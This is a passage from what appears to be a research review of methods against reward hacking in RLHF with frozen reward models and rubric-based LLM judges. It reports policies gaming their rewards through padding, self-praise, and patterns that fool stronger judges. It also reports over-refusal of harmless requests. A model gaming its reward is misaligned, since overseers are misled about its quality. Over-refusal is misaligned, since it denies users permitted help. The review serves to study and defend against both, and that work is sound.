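| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria written for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| EvoRS's final system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
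| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The third row is the most informative for a developer whose reward model will be frozen. The fixed system in that row used everything EvoRS had learned by the end of a run, yet it did worse than a system that changed during training. Perhaps the final rules suited the faults of a well-trained policy and not those of an early one, or perhaps a policy has enough time to find the gaps in any fixed system. The difference is convincing in roleplay, at about five points, but is only 0.7 points in writing. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, EvoRS raised the roleplay score less, from 64.5 to 66.4.

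### Subtracting the features behind an exploit

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, repair a policy after training and don't need access to the original reward model. They collect responses from the policy before and after RLHF and train a new network to tell them apart. This network's score approximates whatever the training rewarded. They then break the score down into thousands of small contributions, called features, and use labelled examples of hacked responses to find the features that are unusually active in them. The repaired reward is

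$$\hat r_{\text{clean}} - \eta\, \hat r_{\text{hack}},$$

where $\hat r_{\text{hack}}$ is the part of the score that comes from the suspect features and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a padded answer gets 2.0 from ordinary features and 1.0 from suspect ones, its reward with $\eta = 0.5$ falls from 3.0 to 1.5. A plain answer with 1.8 and 0.1 falls only from 1.9 to 1.75 and now ranks higher.

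In an artificial test with a known true reward, further training on the repaired reward cut the gap between the proxy and true scores from 1.86 to 0.41. The true score rose from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.78 when using a KL penalty. In a test of excessive caution, the policy's refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused harmful ones about as often as before.

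The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so somebody has to recognise the fault first. Dynalize could supply such examples, though nobody has tested the combination. Beigi and colleagues also worked with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and with well-known faults.

### Letting a program settle what it can

A program that checks answers is harder to fool than a language model, but it may cover only part of what matters. *Cooper* and PRIME suggested that such checks can prevent a collapse. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine such a program with a frozen reward model so that the reward model's score can't override the program's result.

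The HERO method splits the responses to each prompt into those the checker accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores within each group. With a range of 0.05, accepted responses get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05. For example, if two accepted solutions have reward-model scores of 3 and 1, and two rejected ones have scores of 7 and 2, their rewards are 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. The wrong answer with the highest raw score gets a far lower reward than either correct one. Simply adding the reward model's score to the checker's made training unstable.

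The table shows the average accuracy of a policy with 4 billion parameters. The policy started at 48.2% on problems whose answers are easy to check and 47.1% on problems whose answers are hard to check.

| Training problems and reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked, reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easily checked, checker alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easily checked, HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
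| Hard to check, reward model alone | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check, checker alone | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check, HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

When used alone, the checker did badly on the harder training problems because it rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form. On 250 such problems, the strictest of three checkers accepted 10% of the correct responses and the best accepted 68%. The reward model, with a lenient threshold, accepted 92% of the correct responses but also 46% of the wrong ones.

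HERO doesn't correct the reward model's errors among responses with the same result on the check. If the reward model scores padded solutions higher, a padded correct solution still gets a higher reward than a concise correct one. Keeping the reward model's scores in a narrow range may not help when every response fails the check, because standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread across the responses to a prompt. Differences of a few hundredths can then have as much influence as differences between right and wrong answers.

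For open-ended tasks, a developer can use checks for the parts that have definite answers. For example, a program could check whether a paper cited in a piece of advice exists, though not whether the advice is sound. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) uses a rule for prompts with checkable answers and a pretrained reward model for the others. It also adds rewards for several aspects of the policy's behaviour, to discourage reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) combines answer checks in medical question answering with penalties for revealing the answer too early or ignoring the required structure.

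### Policies exploit rubrics and judges too

If a language-model judge replaces or corrects a reward model, the policy can learn to exploit the judge too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models check the judge's verdicts. Among the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit from the weak judge, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

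A stronger judge did not fix gaps in the rubric. In medicine, judges who used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Penalties like Dynalize's could help correct that imbalance.

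A policy can also fool judges that are stronger than itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before scoring produced better policies than judges that don't. But with enough training, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, to see when the policy would start exploiting it. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short pilot could easily have missed the later cases. Hacking tended to start earlier when the rewarded behavior already accompanied good answers. With the self-praise bonus, the policy's score on a health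 benchmark ended at 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

A developer may be able to predict the first exploit before freezing the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the starting policy produces a bad pattern by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose each training step has 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The first should spread sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

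This product identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only six. Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data because their small policy rarely produced them naturally. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Removing bad patterns from the starting policy may therefore protect a frozen judge for a while, but the product can be used to predict exploitation only for patterns that somebody thought to test.

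Randomly dropping rubric criteria during training can also slow hacking. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the full rubric fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, as scored by a stronger judge on science questions. With half the criteria dropped, it fell 16.4 points. That is still a large decline, but the method needs no new labels, no extra calls to the training judge and no change to that judge's weights.

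Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy answer with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two likelihoods move closer together. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' quality score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the measure to decide when to pay for human judgements.

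### Is an added penalty a change to the reward model?

Adding a penalty doesn't change the reward model's weights, so even a licence that forbids modified versions should normally allow it. Other licence terms still apply, such as a ban on commercial use or on training competing models. The method in *IR³* carries more legal risk, because it trains a new network to imitate the reward and some contracts prohibit reverse engineering.

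Penalties are more likely to count as a change under an audit plan. For a medical device, the FDA asks about planned changes to optimisation criteria, and a penalty changes what the policy is trained to maximise. A plan that specifies only the reward model's version number probably wouldn't cover penalties that a language model generates during training, so the developer might need a new submission before releasing the resulting policy.

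The plan could instead authorise the procedure. It would name the models that write and apply the penalties, the interval between updates, the value of $\lambda$ and the tests that the finished policy must pass. It should also cap the total deduction. With all 20 counselling penalties active, a reply that triggered every one would lose 10 points, while the average reward-model score was about 1. A log of every penalty and the steps at which it applied would let an auditor reconstruct the reward.

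A developer could also keep an audited core of criteria fixed and let the others change. *AMARIS* (2026) lets a language model create, edit, delete and reweight criteria but forbids changes to a set of "anchor" criteria. The anchors are meant to keep training stable, but the same division would suit an audit. Fixing the whole list after a pilot would be simpler to approve, though the EvoRS comparison suggests that it would lose much of the benefit. Rubric dropout may be the easiest option to authorise, since the criteria and the judge stay the same and only the random selection of criteria varies.

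### May the judge read the conversations?

Dynalize's judge reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. In the counselling experiment, these were real conversations from a private collection, which the researchers had anonymised. The judge evaluates 512 replies per step, or about 100,000 over 200 steps. The proposer reads only about 1,300 responses in all.

A rule against sharing records can therefore prevent a hospital from using a hosted judge. Sending the judge only the replies would not solve the problem, because replies repeat what patients say. One published example mentions a grandfather's health and something happening on Thursday. But the judge in these experiments was an open model with 35 billion parameters, which a hospital could run itself if it had collected the conversations for a purpose that covers training.

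Keeping the proposer away from private records is easier. The developer can have the policy answer public or specially written prompts, let an outside model look for bad habits in those answers, and bring only the list of penalties into the secure environment. If the proposer reads real conversations instead, somebody should check the list before it leaves that environment, because penalties can quote the conversations. One of the counselling penalties includes the phrase "beat it into submission with logic" as an example.

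The same arrangement helps with a privacy budget. Adding penalties to a privately trained reward model's score uses no more of that model's budget, by the post-processing rule. But if the proposer reads private prompts, every later policy update depends on those prompts through the penalty list, which the usual accounting for DP-SGD doesn't cover. A proposer that reads only a privately trained policy's answers to public prompts adds no privacy loss. The judge can then apply the list to each private prompt's responses during training, as long as the policy updates remain private.
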